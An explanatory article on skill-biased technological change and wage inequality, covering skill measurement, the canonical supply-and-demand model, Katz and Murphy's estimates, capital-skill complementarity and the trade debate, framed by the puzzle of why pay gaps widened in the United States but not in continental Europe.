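# Skill-Biased Technological Change and the Cross-Country Puzzle of Wage Inequality

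## What is skill-biased technological change?

Skill-biased technological change (SBTC) is technical change that raises the demand for skilled workers relative to less-skilled workers at given wages. Economists use the term mostly to explain pay. New equipment or methods lead employers to want more engineers and analysts for every machine operator or clerk, and if universities do not produce enough extra graduates to keep up, graduate pay rises relative to everyone else's. In 1974 the Dutch economist Jan Tinbergen described this as a race between technology and education, in which the pay gap widens whenever technology is ahead. SBTC became the leading explanation of the rise in American wage inequality after about 1980, but it has been less successful at explaining wage inequality in other rich countries.

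Both "skill" and "bias" have narrower meanings here than in ordinary speech, and a good deal of the later argument turns on them.

### Who counts as skilled

A skill is a capability that a worker uses to perform productive tasks. Payroll records don't measure skills directly, so researchers use schooling, experience, occupation and test scores as proxies.

Schooling is the most common measure of skill, because almost every labour survey asks about it. Most research on SBTC divides the workforce into graduates and everyone else. The dividing line is a little arbitrary. For example, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2020), in *Unpacking Skill Bias*, count half of the people who attended college without finishing a degree as graduates and half as non-graduates. Schooling predicts pay well. In a review of the literature, *Skills and human capital in the labor market*, Deming and Silliman (2025) put the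 pay gain from one more year of education at around ten per cent, across many countries and research methods.

Years in school are a weak measure of skill because they are an input. Woessmann (2024) argues in *Skills and Earnings* that a degree records time spent and exams passed, while people also learn from their families and on the job, and two people with the same degree may have had very different teaching. Employers seem to rely on the degree at first and adjust pay as they learn more about a worker's skills. In one study of American men that Woessmann describes, scores on a test of reading and arithmetic had almost no connection with wages when the men started work. After ten years, men who scored one standard deviation higher (roughly the distance from the middle of the range to the top sixth) earned 10.5 per cent more.

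Experience picks up some of what people learn at work. It enters through the standard earnings equation, which the economist Jacob Mincer derived in 1974:

ln(earnings) = α + β × (years of schooling) + f(experience) + error

Here ln is the natural logarithm, α is a constant, β is the proportional gain in pay from an extra year of schooling, and f is a flexible curve, since pay usually climbs quickly early in a career and then flattens. Most surveys do not ask about experience, so researchers estimate it as age minus years of schooling minus six. This estimate counts years out of the workforce as experience, and it counts ten years spent mastering a trade the same as ten years spent repeating one task.

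Occupation comes closer to describing the work people do. But researchers often rank occupations by their average wage, which is a problem when the goal is to explain wages, and a job title can stay the same while the work changes. In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) compare two kinds of American clerk whose routine work was taken over by computers. Accounting clerks lost basic bookkeeping and kept the problem-solving that needs training. Inventory clerks lost the price calculations and the checking against specifications, and kept the counting, stocking and weighing. Between 1980 and 2018, the skill level of accounting clerks rose and that of inventory clerks fell, though their titles stayed the same.

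Tests measure capability most directly. The largest international one, a survey of adults by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), takes about 50 minutes and covers literacy and numeracy. Woessmann reports that across 32 countries, workers who score one standard deviation higher in numeracy earn 20 per cent more on average. Such tests leave out social skills, personality and applied skills such as programming or bookkeeping, and short IQ tests also miss much of what people learn as adults. Comparable international surveys of adult skills go back only to the mid-1990s, too late to show what happened in the 1980s.

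Whether demand for skill appears to have grown or weakened since 2000 can depend on whether skill is measured by degrees or test scores. Deming and Silliman point out that the pay-off to cognitive skills has fallen in the United States and Finland over that period, while the demand for college-educated workers has grown. They conclude that treating skill as a single number is a mistake. They may well be right, but nearly all the work on SBTC does treat it that way, and in practice uses "skilled" to mean "has a degree".

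### Neutral and biased change

Suppose a furniture factory employs technicians and assemblers. One more technician would add 60 chairs a week, one more assembler would add 30, and technicians earn twice as much as assemblers. The manager then rearranges the shop floor so that everything moves 20 per cent faster. An extra technician now adds 72 chairs and an extra assembler 36. The factory makes more, but an extra technician still adds twice as much as an extra assembler, so the manager has no reason to change the mix of staff. Technical change that raises both groups' productivity in the same proportion is called neutral. Total factor productivity, economists' usual measure of technological progress, captures this kind of change, which by definition cannot explain why one group's pay rises relative to another's.

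Suppose the manager had bought computer-controlled cutting machines instead, so that an extra technician adds 99 chairs and an extra assembler 33. A technician still costs twice as much as an assembler but now adds three times as many chairs. The change is skill-biased because the factory now wants more technicians for each assembler at the old wages. If only one factory makes this change, it can hire a few more technicians without affecting their pay. If every factory does and the country cannot train technicians quickly, employers bid up technicians' pay. How far it rises depends on how easily employers can replace one kind of worker with the other, which economists call the elasticity of substitution.

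The assembler's contribution also went up, from 30 chairs to 33. Bias concerns the ratio, so a skill-biased change can leave everybody better off. Acemoglu, Kong and Restrepo (2025) note in *Tasks at work* that SBTC in the standard models always raises the real wages of low-skill workers, even while it widens the gap. That prediction is hard to reconcile with the stagnant or falling real wages of less-educated Americans in recent decades.

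Economists cannot observe skill bias directly in a real economy, so they infer it from what other factors leave unexplained. If graduates become more plentiful and their relative pay still rises, something must have raised the demand for them, and economists attribute that increase to technology. In *Skill-Biased Technical Change*, an entry for a dictionary of economics, Violante concedes that such a residual is a "black box" until someone identifies the mechanism behind it.

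### Why automation is a different thing

Automation is the use of machines or software to do tasks that workers did before. Skill bias refers to how a technology changes the relative demand for more and less skilled workers. Either can occur without the other. Acemoglu and colleagues give the example of a better drill, which makes a worker more productive at drilling without taking over any task. Design software that lets an engineer test twice as many parts in a day may raise the demand for engineers without replacing anyone. Automation can also reduce the demand for skill, when a machine takes over a task that highly trained people used to do.

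The effect of automation on wage inequality depends on whose tasks the machines take over. Welding robots replaced mostly less-skilled workers, and Acemoglu and Restrepo show that such automation widens the gap between skilled and unskilled pay. Office software took over the work of clerks, who were nearer the middle of the pay scale. The classic cases for skilled work are from the industrial revolution, when machines took over spinning, weaving and knitting from trained artisans. Acemoglu and Restrepo add that artificial intelligence may do the same to tasks that now employ skilled people. Skilled workers can also lose tasks without automation, through what they call standardisation, when someone simplifies a complex job until unskilled workers can do it cheaply.

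Whether the early factory was skill-biased depends on which skills are counted. Violante cites its replacement of the artisan's workshop as a notable case of technology biased against skill. Katz (2025), in *Beyond the Race between Education and Technology*, says the same shift raised demand for more-educated workers, and points to the rising pay of clerks relative to production workers in nineteenth-century America. The two accounts are compatible because the factory devalued the skills artisans learned as apprentices but needed the skills clerks learned in school.

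Automation can raise or lower an occupation's pay, depending on which tasks it removes. It took over the easier part of the accounting clerk's job and the harder part of the inventory clerk's. Relative to the rest of the workforce, pay rose for accounting clerks and fell for inventory clerks. Employment fell for accounting clerks, because fewer people were now qualified for the work, and rose for inventory clerks, because more people were. A new machine can also widen or narrow the gap between a stronger and a weaker worker who both use it. In the model of *Automation Experiments and Inequality* (2025), the effect depends on what the machine can do and on whether the worker who is better at one task is also better at the others, not on how skilled the two are in absolute terms. If the machine takes over the one task at which the weaker worker was better, the gap widens.

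Some economists, such as Acemoglu and Restrepo, use the term SBTC only for technology that makes graduates more productive at everything they do, and treat automation as a rival explanation for wage inequality. Under the broader definition used here, a robot that replaces unskilled welders counts as SBTC as well as automation, but a loom that replaces master weavers does not, because it replaces skilled workers.

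### How economists measure pay gaps

The college premium is the average pay gap between graduates and workers with only secondary schooling, usually adjusted for age or experience. Violante gives a ratio of 1.7 for the United States in 1995, meaning that graduates earned 70 per cent more.

Most research reports such gaps in log points, which are the difference between the natural logarithms of two wages, multiplied by 100. Log points are close to percentages for small changes, but the two diverge as the change grows. In Autor and Thompson's data, the average log hourly wage of inventory clerks, adjusted for inflation, fell from 2.66 in 1980 to 2.52 in 2018. That is a fall of 14 log points, or 13 per cent in dollars, from $14.30 to $12.43. For accounting clerks it rose from 2.57 to 2.90, which is 33 log points, or 39 per cent in dollars, from $13.07 to $18.17. The 1995 college premium of 70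 per cent is equivalent to 53 log points.

Log points are useful for measuring wage gaps because they can be added together, unlike percentages. The 90/10 gap is the log difference between wages at the 90th and 10th percentiles. It splits exactly into a 90/50 gap, between the top and the middle, and a 50/10 gap, between the middle and the bottom. The Economic Policy Institute's *Overall and composition-adjusted changes in upper-tail and lower-tail inequality, 1979–2007* presents American wages this way.

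Within-group inequality is the spread of pay among people of the same education, age and sex, such as the gap between two 40-year-old women with law degrees, one in a county office and the other at a corporate firm. This spread is large, and Deming and Silliman estimate that differences in education account for only about a third of the variation in American earnings.

Top income shares measure the fraction of a country's income that goes to the richest one or ten per cent. Researchers usually compute them from tax records and normally count profits, dividends and rents as well as wages. The 90/10 gap does not depend on incomes above the 90th percentile, so the incomes of the top one per cent could double without changing it. The wage measures all leave out people without a job, so if a country's least-skilled workers lose their jobs, its measured pay gaps may stay flat or even shrink.

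The college premium and the 90/10 gap are not interchangeable, though people often treat them as if they were. An example with five workers and invented hourly wages in dollars shows the difference.

| Worker | Degree | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaner | no | 10 | 8 |
| Driver | no | 15 | 15 |
| Electrician | no | 20 | 22 |
| Teacher | yes | 24 | 20 |
| Lawyer | yes | 36 | 40 |

The two graduates average $30 in both columns and the other three workers average $15, so graduates still earn twice as much and the college premium has not changed. (Averaging log wages, as most studies do, changes the premium by less than half a log point.) Each of the five workers represents a fifth of the distribution, so the cleaner is at the 10th percentile and the lawyer is at the 90th. The lawyer used to earn 3.6 times as much as the cleaner and now earns five times as much. The 90/10 gap has widened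 from 128 to 161 log points, and all of the widening occurred within the two education groups.

According to Katz's figures, rising returns to education can explain 75 per cent of the increase in American wage inequality between 1980 and 2000, but only 33 per cent of the increase between 2000 and 2023. A theory that explains the college premium therefore explains much less of the increase in inequality after 2000 than in the two decades before.

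### The puzzle

Acemoglu (2002), in *Cross-Country Inequality Trends*, thought it plausible that most rich economies have fairly quick access to the same technologies. If those technologies raise the demand for skill, pay gaps should have widened at a similar pace across the rich world. Instead, during the 1980s they widened sharply in the United States and Britain, and much less or not at all in continental Europe. Either the shared technologies did not raise the demand for skill equally everywhere, or something in Europe, such as a faster-growing supply of graduates or the way unions and governments set wages, kept the higher demand from widening pay gaps as much.

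## How does the model turn technology into a wider pay gap?

Pay gaps in continental Europe look puzzlingly small only when compared with an estimate of how much they should have grown. Economists usually get that estimate from a small supply-and-demand model developed from Tinbergen's idea of a race between technology and education.

### Tinbergen's race

In a 1975 book, Tinbergen measured inequality by the average income of graduates relative to the overall average, which equals graduates' share of national income divided by their share of the workforce. If graduates are 10 per cent of workers and earn 20 per cent of income, the average graduate earns twice the overall average. Tinbergen assumed that technology raises graduates' share of income as a country grows richer, because more complex production needs more educated people. Universities raise graduates' share of the workforce by turning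 out more of them. The gap narrows only while the workforce share grows faster than the income share.

The fraction is true by arithmetic, but Tinbergen also assumed that the number of graduates does not affect the share of income they earn as a group. That holds only if the elasticity of substitution between graduates and other workers is exactly one, so that a one per cent rise in the number of graduates per other worker lowers graduates' relative pay by one per cent.

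Tinbergen projected both shares to 1990 and expected education to outpace technology in the Netherlands and the United States. He forecast that the Dutch pay gap would shrink by 35 to 48 per cent in twenty years. The American economist Robert Haveman (1976) pointed out in *A Review Article on Jan Tinbergen's Income Distribution* that the American forecast of demand extended a line through nine observations spread over 63 years. He also listed studies that put the elasticity at anything from two to twelve or more. If those estimates were right, extra graduates would reduce the gap much less than Tinbergen thought.

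### The two-skill model

Later economists kept the race and let the elasticity take any value. The result, which they call the canonical model, describes an economy with H skilled workers and L less-skilled workers. In Acemoglu's notation, total output Y is

Y = [(Al × L)^ρ + (Ah × H)^ρ]^(1/ρ)

In the model, Ah is the productivity of each skilled worker and Al that of each less-skilled worker, and technological change raises one or both. The parameter ρ, which is at most 1, determines how well one kind of work can replace the other. The elasticity of substitution is σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If the wages of skilled workers rise by 1 per cent relative to those of less-skilled workers, employers cut the number of skilled workers per less-skilled worker by σ per cent. Economists call this a constant elasticity of substitution production function because σ is the same whatever the mix of workers.

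To get from output to pay, start with what one more worker of each kind adds. Differentiating the production function gives

extra output from a skilled worker = Y^(1−ρ) × Ah^ρ × H^(ρ−1)

extra output from a less-skilled worker = Y^(1−ρ) × Al^ρ × L^(ρ−1)

In a competitive market, employers hire until the wage equals what the last worker adds. Acemoglu shows that a weaker assumption will do: workers may receive only a fraction of what they add, as long as the fraction is the same for both groups, because it cancels in the next step. Dividing the first line by the second also removes Y, and leaves relative pay:

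wH/wL = (Ah/Al)^ρ × (H/L)^(ρ−1)

Since ρ equals (σ − 1)/σ, and ρ − 1 equals −1/σ, taking logarithms gives the equation on which most of the research on SBTC rests:

ln(premium) = ((σ − 1)/σ) × ln(Ah/Al) − (1/σ) × ln(H/L)

The left side is the college premium in logs. The last term is the effect of education. When the relative supply of skills, H/L, rises, the premium falls, and it falls further when σ is smaller. The middle term is the effect of technology. It depends on how much more productive skilled workers are than others, multiplied by a number that also depends on σ. The table gives the change in the premium, in log points, after a rise of 10 log points in either relative supply or relative productivity.

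| σ | Relative supply (H/L) up 10 | Relative productivity (Ah/Al) up 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −20 | −10 |
| 1 | −10 | 0 |
| 1.41 | −7.1 | +2.9 |
| 4 | −2.5 | +7.5 |

In the top row of the last column, skilled workers become more productive but their relative pay falls. Suppose each operation at a hospital takes one hour from a surgeon and one hour from each of three nurses, and nobody can do anyone else's job. If a new instrument halves the surgeon's time, the hospital still cannot do more operations without more nurses. It now has twice the surgeons it needs, so their relative pay falls. When σ is below one, the economy works somewhat like this hospital, and technology raises the demand for skill by making less-skilled workers more productive. When σ is above one, employers find enough extra uses for the more productive workers that their relative pay rises. When σ is exactly one, the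 extra uses offset the reduced need for those workers, and relative pay does not change.

Technology can still widen the premium in that last case, where σ is one, as Tinbergen assumed. Katz's version of the model has a second technology term, α, which is the share of work activities that goes to skilled workers. A rise in α widens the premium whatever the value of σ, and it corresponds to the rising income share in Tinbergen's fraction. Technology can therefore be skill-biased by making skilled workers better at what they do or by changing how much of the work calls for them. Data on wages and numbers of workers are not enough to distinguish the two.

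Tinbergen (1977), in *Income Distribution*, conceded that his earlier examples, which relied on schooling alone, were too restricted. He had since studied how the Dutch company AKZO graded its jobs and found that four separate characteristics explained about 85 per cent of the variation in pay there. The canonical model instead divides workers only into skilled and less skilled, largely because a simple model is easier to estimate from a short run of annual data.

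### What Katz and Murphy found

The estimates that made the model famous come from Katz and Murphy (1992), *Changes in Relative Wages, 1963-1987*. They used 25 consecutive annual rounds of the Current Population Survey, the main American household survey of work and pay, covering about 1.4 million workers. They sorted these workers into 320 groups by sex, schooling and experience. They measured each group's pay by the weekly wages of its full-time workers, and its supply by the total hours all its members worked, full-time or not.

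The model has only two levels of schooling, so workers at four levels were converted into high-school and college "equivalents". A worker with some college but no degree counted as 0.69 of a high-school graduate and 0.29 of a college graduate, because the wages of such workers had tracked those of the other two groups in roughly those proportions.

The college wage premium rose in the 1960s, fell in the 1970s and rose steeply in the 1980s. Among workers with up to five years' experience, college graduates earned 1.61 times as much as high-school graduates in 1969, 1.44 times as much in 1979 and 1.82 times as much in 1987. The supply of college equivalents relative to high-school equivalents grew by about 4.5 per cent a year over the whole period, but it grew faster in the 1970s, when the premium fell, and more slowly in the 1960s and 1980s.

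This timing suggested a very simple account, in which demand for graduates grew steadily and supply did not. Katz and Murphy tested it by regressing the log premium on relative supply and the calendar year:

ln(premium) = −0.709 × ln(relative supply) + 0.033 × year + constant

In the model's equation, the coefficient on supply is −1/σ, so σ is 1/0.709, or about 1.41. The coefficient on the year replaces the whole technology term. It means that the premium would have risen by about 3.3 log points a year if the relative supply of graduates had not changed.

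Suppose relative supply grows by 2 per cent a year. At these estimates, demand raises the premium by 3.3 log points a year and supply lowers it by 0.709 × 2, or 1.4, so the premium rises by 1.9 log points a year and about 19 over a decade. If graduates began by earning 50 per cent more than other workers, they would end the decade earning 81 per cent more. If relative supply grows by 5 per cent a year instead, the premium falls by about 2.5 log points in ten years. The premium stays constant when relative supply grows by 3.3 divided by 0.709, or about 4.65 per cent a year. Actual growth in supply was close to that on average between 1963 and 1987, which is why the premium had little overall trend despite its swings.

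The estimates are less precise than this arithmetic makes them look. The standard error on the supply coefficient is 0.150, so a range of two standard errors either way puts σ between about 1.0 and 2.4. The regression accounts for 52 per cent of the variation in the premium and fits poorly from the late 1970s to the early 1980s. Katz and Murphy wrote that they were "somewhat skeptical" of an elasticity estimated from 25 annual observations that were not independent of each other. The model's later record is mixed too, since Katz finds that an updated version overpredicts the premium in the 2020s.

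The premium might also change because the ability of graduates changes. If colleges admit weaker students, for instance, average graduate pay will fall even if the market values skill as highly as before. Katz and Murphy discounted this explanation because the premium moved in much the same way when they followed the same cohorts over time, and a cohort's mix of ability should change little after its members leave school.

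### What the trend contains

The trend is a residual, so its 3.3 log points a year include anything that pushed the premium up steadily over the period. Computers, rising imports or the decline of unions may each have contributed.

Katz and Murphy calculated how far employment had shifted towards industries and occupations that use many graduates. These shifts explained about a third of the growth in demand for graduates that the model required. Most of the rest had to come from employers in the same line of work wanting more graduates than before, which Katz and Murphy thought was likely to reflect SBTC.

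The trend is also too large to be plausibly explained by skilled workers becoming more productive relative to others. With σ at 1.41, a rise of 1 log point in Ah/Al raises the premium by only 0.29 log points, as in the table. To add 3.3 log points a year to the premium, Ah/Al would have to grow by about 11 log points a year, which compounds to a fifteen-fold increase between 1963 and 1987. A rising α avoids this problem, but the canonical model does not explain which work moved to graduates or why.

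Whether the data show technology speeding up in the 1980s also depends on σ. Katz and Murphy picked values of σ and worked out how demand must have changed to produce the observed wages and quantities. With σ between 0.5 and 1, demand for graduates grew fairly steadily throughout. With moderate or high values, including 4, demand growth slowed in the 1970s and accelerated greatly in the 1980s. The same data therefore fit both a surge in demand set off by computers and steady demand growth combined with slower growth in the supply of graduates.

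### Putting machines in place of the trend

Katz and Murphy's framework counts the effect of all other inputs, including machinery, as part of the demand for skill. Krusell, Ohanian and colleagues (2000), in *Capital-skill Complementarity and Inequality*, measured machinery separately. They proposed that new equipment substitutes more easily for less-skilled workers than for skilled ones, which economists call capital-skill complementarity. For example, a warehouse that installs a conveyor belt needs fewer people to carry boxes, while an architect's office that buys faster computers gets more out of each architect.

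The model's four inputs are structures, equipment, skilled labour and unskilled labour. Equipment is combined with skilled labour first, then with unskilled labour, so the elasticity of substitution between equipment and skilled labour can differ from that between equipment and unskilled labour. Complementarity between equipment and skill requires the second elasticity to be larger. When equipment gets cheaper, firms buy more of it, so each skilled worker has more to work with. This raises the output added by an extra skilled worker more than that added by an extra unskilled worker, and the skill premium rises. Training more skilled workers lowers the premium by making them less scarce and by leaving each with less equipment.

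Krusell and colleagues estimated the model on American data for 1963 to 1992, when the quality-adjusted price of equipment fell by 4.3 per cent a year relative to other goods. They found an elasticity of substitution between equipment and skilled labour of 0.67, well below one. Changes in the measured quantities of equipment and labour accounted for most of the variation in the skill premium, without an unexplained trend in technology.

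Measuring technology with a price index for equipment improves on using a time trend, because the index can be checked. But the results depend heavily on getting the index right. Two follow-up studies share the original's title, *Capital-skill complementarity and inequality*. Polgreen and Silos (2008) used other measures of the capital stock and got predicted premiums that "bear little resemblance to the data". Maliar, Maliar and Tsener (2022) extended the data to 2017 and found that the model still tracked the premium well. But their estimates imply that equipment earned a return of around 35 to 40 per cent a year, which is implausibly high according to Ohanian, Orak and Shen (2021) in *Revisiting Capital-Skill Complementarity, Inequality, and Labor Share*.

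Ohanian and colleagues ran their own test on data up to 2019. After 1992 the relative price of equipment fell even faster, by 6.6 per cent a year, and by 2019 the stock of equipment was more than eighty times its 1963 level. They estimated the elasticity of substitution between equipment and skilled labour at 0.72 to 0.76, which implies slightly weaker complementarity than the original estimate. The model still followed the skill premium closely, but it overestimated labour's share of income by two to four percentage points at the end of the period.

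The stock of equipment rises almost every year, much like a time trend, so evidence from separate industries helps more than another decade of national data would. Valdes-Bobes (2025), in *Industry Workforce Heterogeneity and Wage Inequality*, estimated the same model for 53 American industries between 1988 and 2018 and found complementarity in 44 of them. This suggests that the national result is more than a coincidence of two rising trends, although the strength of the effect varied widely across industries.

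### What ought to be true if the model is right

The canonical model treats technology as a residual, so a good fit to the American premium is weak evidence for SBTC. The model also makes predictions about other data, and those could more easily prove false.

If technological change favors skilled workers, employers should use more of them within each industry even as they become more expensive. Suppose instead that the skill premium rose because consumers switched their spending from furniture to software, which takes more graduates to make. Furniture factories would have to pay graduates more without having any new use for them, so they would employ fewer graduates per assembler. A technology that changes how furniture is made can lead them to employ more. Skill upgrading within industries and individual plants, despite rising skill prices, is the first reason Katz gives for reading the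 American trends as SBTC. It makes shifts in consumer spending an unlikely explanation for most of the change, though it does not identify the technology.

The premium should also respond to the supply of graduates. Katz and Murphy's estimates imply that a 1 per cent rise in the ratio of graduates to other workers lowers it by about 0.7 per cent. If pay gaps depended only on unions or notions of fair pay, an unusually large graduating class would not affect them.

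For the cross-country puzzle, the important consequence is that demand for skill should shift by the same amount wherever employers have the same technology. Write the model's equation for two countries, take the change over a decade in each, and subtract one from the other. If technology changed in the same way in both, the technology term disappears, and what remains is

difference in the change in ln(premium) = −(1/σ) × difference in the change in ln(H/L)

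Suppose relative supply grows by 2 per cent a year in one country and 4 per cent in another. With σ at 1.41, the premium should grow about 14 log points less in the second country over a decade, whatever the pace of technological change. Economists still disagree about the size of σ, and the larger it is, the less differences in supply can explain the gap between countries.

H and L include only employed workers. If a minimum wage or a union agreement keeps the premium from rising, employers in the model hire fewer less-skilled workers, so the ratio of skilled to less-skilled employment rises and the equation still holds. Acemoglu uses this property to test explanations based on education and on wage-setting institutions with a single calculation, since under both, the ratio should rise faster in a country with a flatter premium.

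The version of the model with equipment places slightly weaker restrictions on the data. Rich countries can buy much the same machines at similar prices, but the skill premium depends on how much equipment firms install for each skilled worker. Demand for skill could therefore shift differently in two countries with access to the same technology if firms in one of them bought less equipment.

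## Why did the model dominate research by the early 1990s?

The supply-and-demand model became the standard account of American inequality because it fit the rise in graduates' wages relative to those of other workers after 1980, even though graduates were becoming steadily more common.

### The American record

In the late 1960s unusually many young American men went to college, partly because students could defer the Vietnam draft. They reached the labour market in the 1970s. Bound and Johnson (1995), in *What Are the Causes of Rising Wage Inequality in the United States?*, calculate that the relative supply of skills grew by 4.2 per cent a year between 1973 and 1979 and by 2.9 per cent a year between 1979 and 1988. The college premium fell somewhat while supply was growing faster.

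The college wage premium then rose for two decades. McKay (2025) reports in *What happened to the college wage premium?* that graduates earned about 39 per cent more than workers with a high-school education in 1980 and 79 per cent more in 2000. The level depends on the sample and method. Helpman (2017), in *Globalisation and wage inequality*, uses a series that starts higher, at 48 per cent in 1979, and reaches 63 per cent by 1987. Meanwhile, graduates' share of employment kept growing, from 19 per cent in 1979 to 24 per cent in 1988, and by 2000 they made up 31 per cent of the labour force aged 25 and over.

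Bound and Johnson's figures for men with about five years' experience show where the gap came from. Hourly wages are in 1993 dollars.

| | 1973 | 1979 | 1988 | 1993 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-school graduates | 11.03 | 10.43 | 8.92 | 7.73 |
| College graduates | 14.30 | 13.25 | 14.84 | 13.18 |
| Ratio | 1.30 | 1.27 | 1.66 | 1.71 |

Between 1979 and 1988, the young graduates' pay rose by 12 per cent and the other group's fell by 14 per cent. In the model, technology can cause such a fall only by raising α, the share of work that goes to skilled workers. *Skill Biased Technological Change and Rising Wage Inequality* (Card and DiNardo, 2002) calls this "extensive" SBTC and gives the example of robots in manufacturing, which lower what an extra unskilled worker adds to output.

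### Why the argument points to demand

When the number of graduates and their relative pay both rise, economists infer that demand for graduates has grown. If a shortage had raised their pay instead, employers would have hired fewer of them.

Bound and Johnson put the elasticity of substitution at about 1.5 and the growth of the premium between 1979 and 1988 at 1.6 per cent a year. With supply growing by 2.9 per cent a year, the model implies that demand pushed the premium up by about 3.5 per cent a year, close to the trend Katz and Murphy found.

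By the same arithmetic, if relative supply had kept growing at its 1970s rate, the premium would have risen by only about 0.7 per cent a year in the 1980s, less than half the actual rate. Bound and Johnson also estimate that without the draft-era bulge of graduates, the premium would have started rising in the 1970s. The turning point can therefore be explained without a technological revolution in 1980. The figures still imply decades of growth in demand. Bound and Johnson calculate that relative demand for skill had to rise by over 400 per cent for the premium to be roughly the same in 1993 as in 1940.

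All this assumes that supply and demand set wages. If unions or a minimum wage had held up the pay of less-educated workers and then weakened, the premium could have risen without any change in technology. Bound and Johnson (1992) compared the competing explanations in a single framework in *Changes in the Structure of Wages in the 1980's*. They concluded that biased technological change was the major cause, that slower growth in the supply of graduates contributed, and that neither trade nor the decline of unions seemed very important.

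In their 1995 article, they also ran a simple check on whether the market was paying for education or just for office work, comparing the growth of median weekly earnings across occupations, separately for men and women. Between 1979 and 1988, earnings grew about 3 log points more in an occupation with ten percentage points more graduates. Once they controlled for the share of graduates, whether the job was white-collar made no difference. That fits a rising demand for schooling, but it doesn't show why demand rose. Bound and Johnson admitted that their case for technology was "largely circumstantial", since it rested on what the other explanations left unexplained.

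### Pay gaps among similar workers

Education accounts for only a minority of the variation in earnings, so a theory of the college premium alone would have left most inequality unexplained. Chinhui Juhn, Kevin Murphy and Brooks Pierce (1993) extended the technology account to within-group inequality. As Card and DiNardo set it out, their idea was that every worker has some total amount of skill, part of which surveys record (schooling, experience) and part of which they miss. In logs,

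wage = price of skill × (measured skill + unmeasured skill)

Suppose a graduate earns 40 log points more than a school-leaver, and one electrician earns 30 log points more than another with the same training because she solves harder problems. If technology raises the price of skill by a tenth, both gaps widen, the first to 44 log points and the second to 33.

The model does not quite fit the timing. Bound and Johnson note that within-group inequality began to rise in the 1970s, when the college premium was falling, and a single price of skill cannot rise and fall at once. The glut of graduates could explain both trends if schooling and unmeasured skill have separate prices and the extra graduates pushed down only the price of schooling. But this makes the theory harder to test, because unmeasured skill is then whatever spreads out the pay of similar workers, and luck or a shift in bargaining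 power between firms would look the same in the data.

### What changed inside industries

Employers' hiring gave more direct evidence. In *Changes in the Demand for Skilled Labor within U.S. Manufacturing*, Berman, Bound and Griliches (1994) used the government's annual survey of manufacturers to follow 450 American industries through the 1980s. Such surveys do not record schooling, so they treated all employees other than production workers, including managers, engineers and clerks, as skilled.

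They wanted to know whether skilled employment grew because skill-intensive industries expanded or because each industry changed its own mix. The standard calculation separates the two:

change in skilled share = Σ (change in industry's share of jobs × its average skilled share) + Σ (change in industry's skilled share × its average share of jobs)

The first sum measures the shift between industries and the second measures the shift within them. For example, an economy might have two industries, furniture and instruments. Furniture's share of jobs falls from 60 to 55 per cent, and the skilled share of its workers rises from 20 to 25 per cent. Instruments' share of jobs rises from 40 to 45 per cent, and the skilled share of its workers rises from 60 to 65 per cent. Overall, the skilled share rises from 36 to 43 per cent. Two of those seven points come from jobs moving into instruments, and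 five come from changes within the two industries.

The real figures were similar to these invented ones. Helpman reports that more than 70 per cent of the rise in skilled employment in American manufacturing happened within industries. Berman and colleagues concluded that the main explanation was technology that saved production labour, since changes in demand from imports or a military build-up should mainly have moved jobs between industries. They also found that the shift towards skilled workers was larger in industries that invested more in computers and in research and development.

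Dividing workers into production and non-production is a crude measure of skill, but it tracks education. Berman and Machin (2000), in *Skill-Biased Technology Transfer*, cite matched American records from 1990 in which 76 per cent of non-production workers had at least some college education, while 61 per cent of production workers had no more than a high-school education. The measure probably understates skill upgrading, because about half of the upgrading in the 1980s took place within the two categories, as when a plant replaces a machinist with a better-trained one.

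The link to computers is weaker because it is a correlation, and a firm that has decided to hire more engineers will buy computers for them. Evidence from single plants, which captures such details better, was mixed. Berman and Machin cite one study in which plants that adopted new production technology did not shift towards non-production workers, but those that invested in computers did. Case studies were more consistent, with the US Bureau of Labor Statistics almost always mentioning innovations that reduced the need for production workers.

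### The case for trade

In the early 1990s the main alternative to technology as an explanation for rising wage inequality was foreign competition. The United States was importing more from countries with many low-paid workers and had developed a persistent trade deficit. The argument was based on a theorem that Wolfgang Stolper and Paul Samuelson published in 1941. If imported shirts become cheaper, American shirt factories shrink and lay off mostly less-educated workers. Growing industries, such as aircraft or software, need few such workers for each graduate, so they will hire all those laid off only if less-educated workers' wages fall relative to graduates' wages. The graduate wage premium rises, and every industry ends up with a higher ratio of less-educated workers to graduates than before.

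That last step contradicts Berman and colleagues' finding that industries were moving the other way. Helpman describes other predictions that failed. The prices of goods made by less-skilled workers should have fallen relative to other prices in the 1980s. Robert Lawrence and Matthew Slaughter found no sign of this, and Edward Leamer found that the relative price of textiles and clothing fell by 30 per cent in the 1970s but changed little in the 1980s. The theorem also implies that the premium should fall in poorer countries as they open up to trade, but it rose after Mexico, Colombia, Brazil and others cut their tariffs.

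Economists also tried to measure the effect of trade by counting the labour that imports contain. A country that imports shirts is in effect importing the labour of the people who sewed them, so one can add those workers to the domestic supply, subtract the workers who make its exports, and use the model to calculate the effect on pay. Helpman reports that George Borjas and two colleagues did this for 1980 to 1995 and found that trade with less-developed countries accounted for 5 per cent of the rise in the American college premium, and immigration for another 5 per cent.

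Not everyone accepted these small numbers. Borjas himself, with Valerie Ramey, had argued in 1994 that among many possible causes only the trade deficit in durable goods, such as cars and machinery, consistently tracked the premium. These industries paid less-educated workers unusually well, so losing them could hurt those workers more than the industries' size suggests. Borjas and Ramey estimated that closing the trade deficit would soon have returned the premium to its 1979 level. Bound and Johnson answered that the sector was too small, because it and mining together employed only 15 per cent of high-school graduates by 1988. Their preferred estimates attributed between 7 and 11 per cent of the premium's rise in the 1980s to the deficit, though they allowed that it might explain as much as a quarter. Two series rising together over a single decade is weak evidence that one caused the other,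 and the same objection applies to computers.

Leamer challenged the logic of the technology account. If a small country sells its goods at world prices and technology makes each graduate as productive as 1.2 graduates used to be, graduates' pay rises by 20 per cent and nobody else's changes. Firms have no reason to change their mix of skilled and unskilled work, measured in effective units, so the extra skilled work goes to skill-intensive industries. On this view the technology account also predicts shifts between industries, which the data did not show. Paul Krugman replied that this holds only if the new technology stays in one small country. If it spreads to many countries at once, they all produce more skill-intensive goods, world prices change, and the outcome can match the American pattern. Helpman sides with Krugman, because skill upgrading appeared in the same industries in many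 countries. The technology account therefore depends on countries sharing the technology, so the flat pay gaps of continental Europe are a problem for it.

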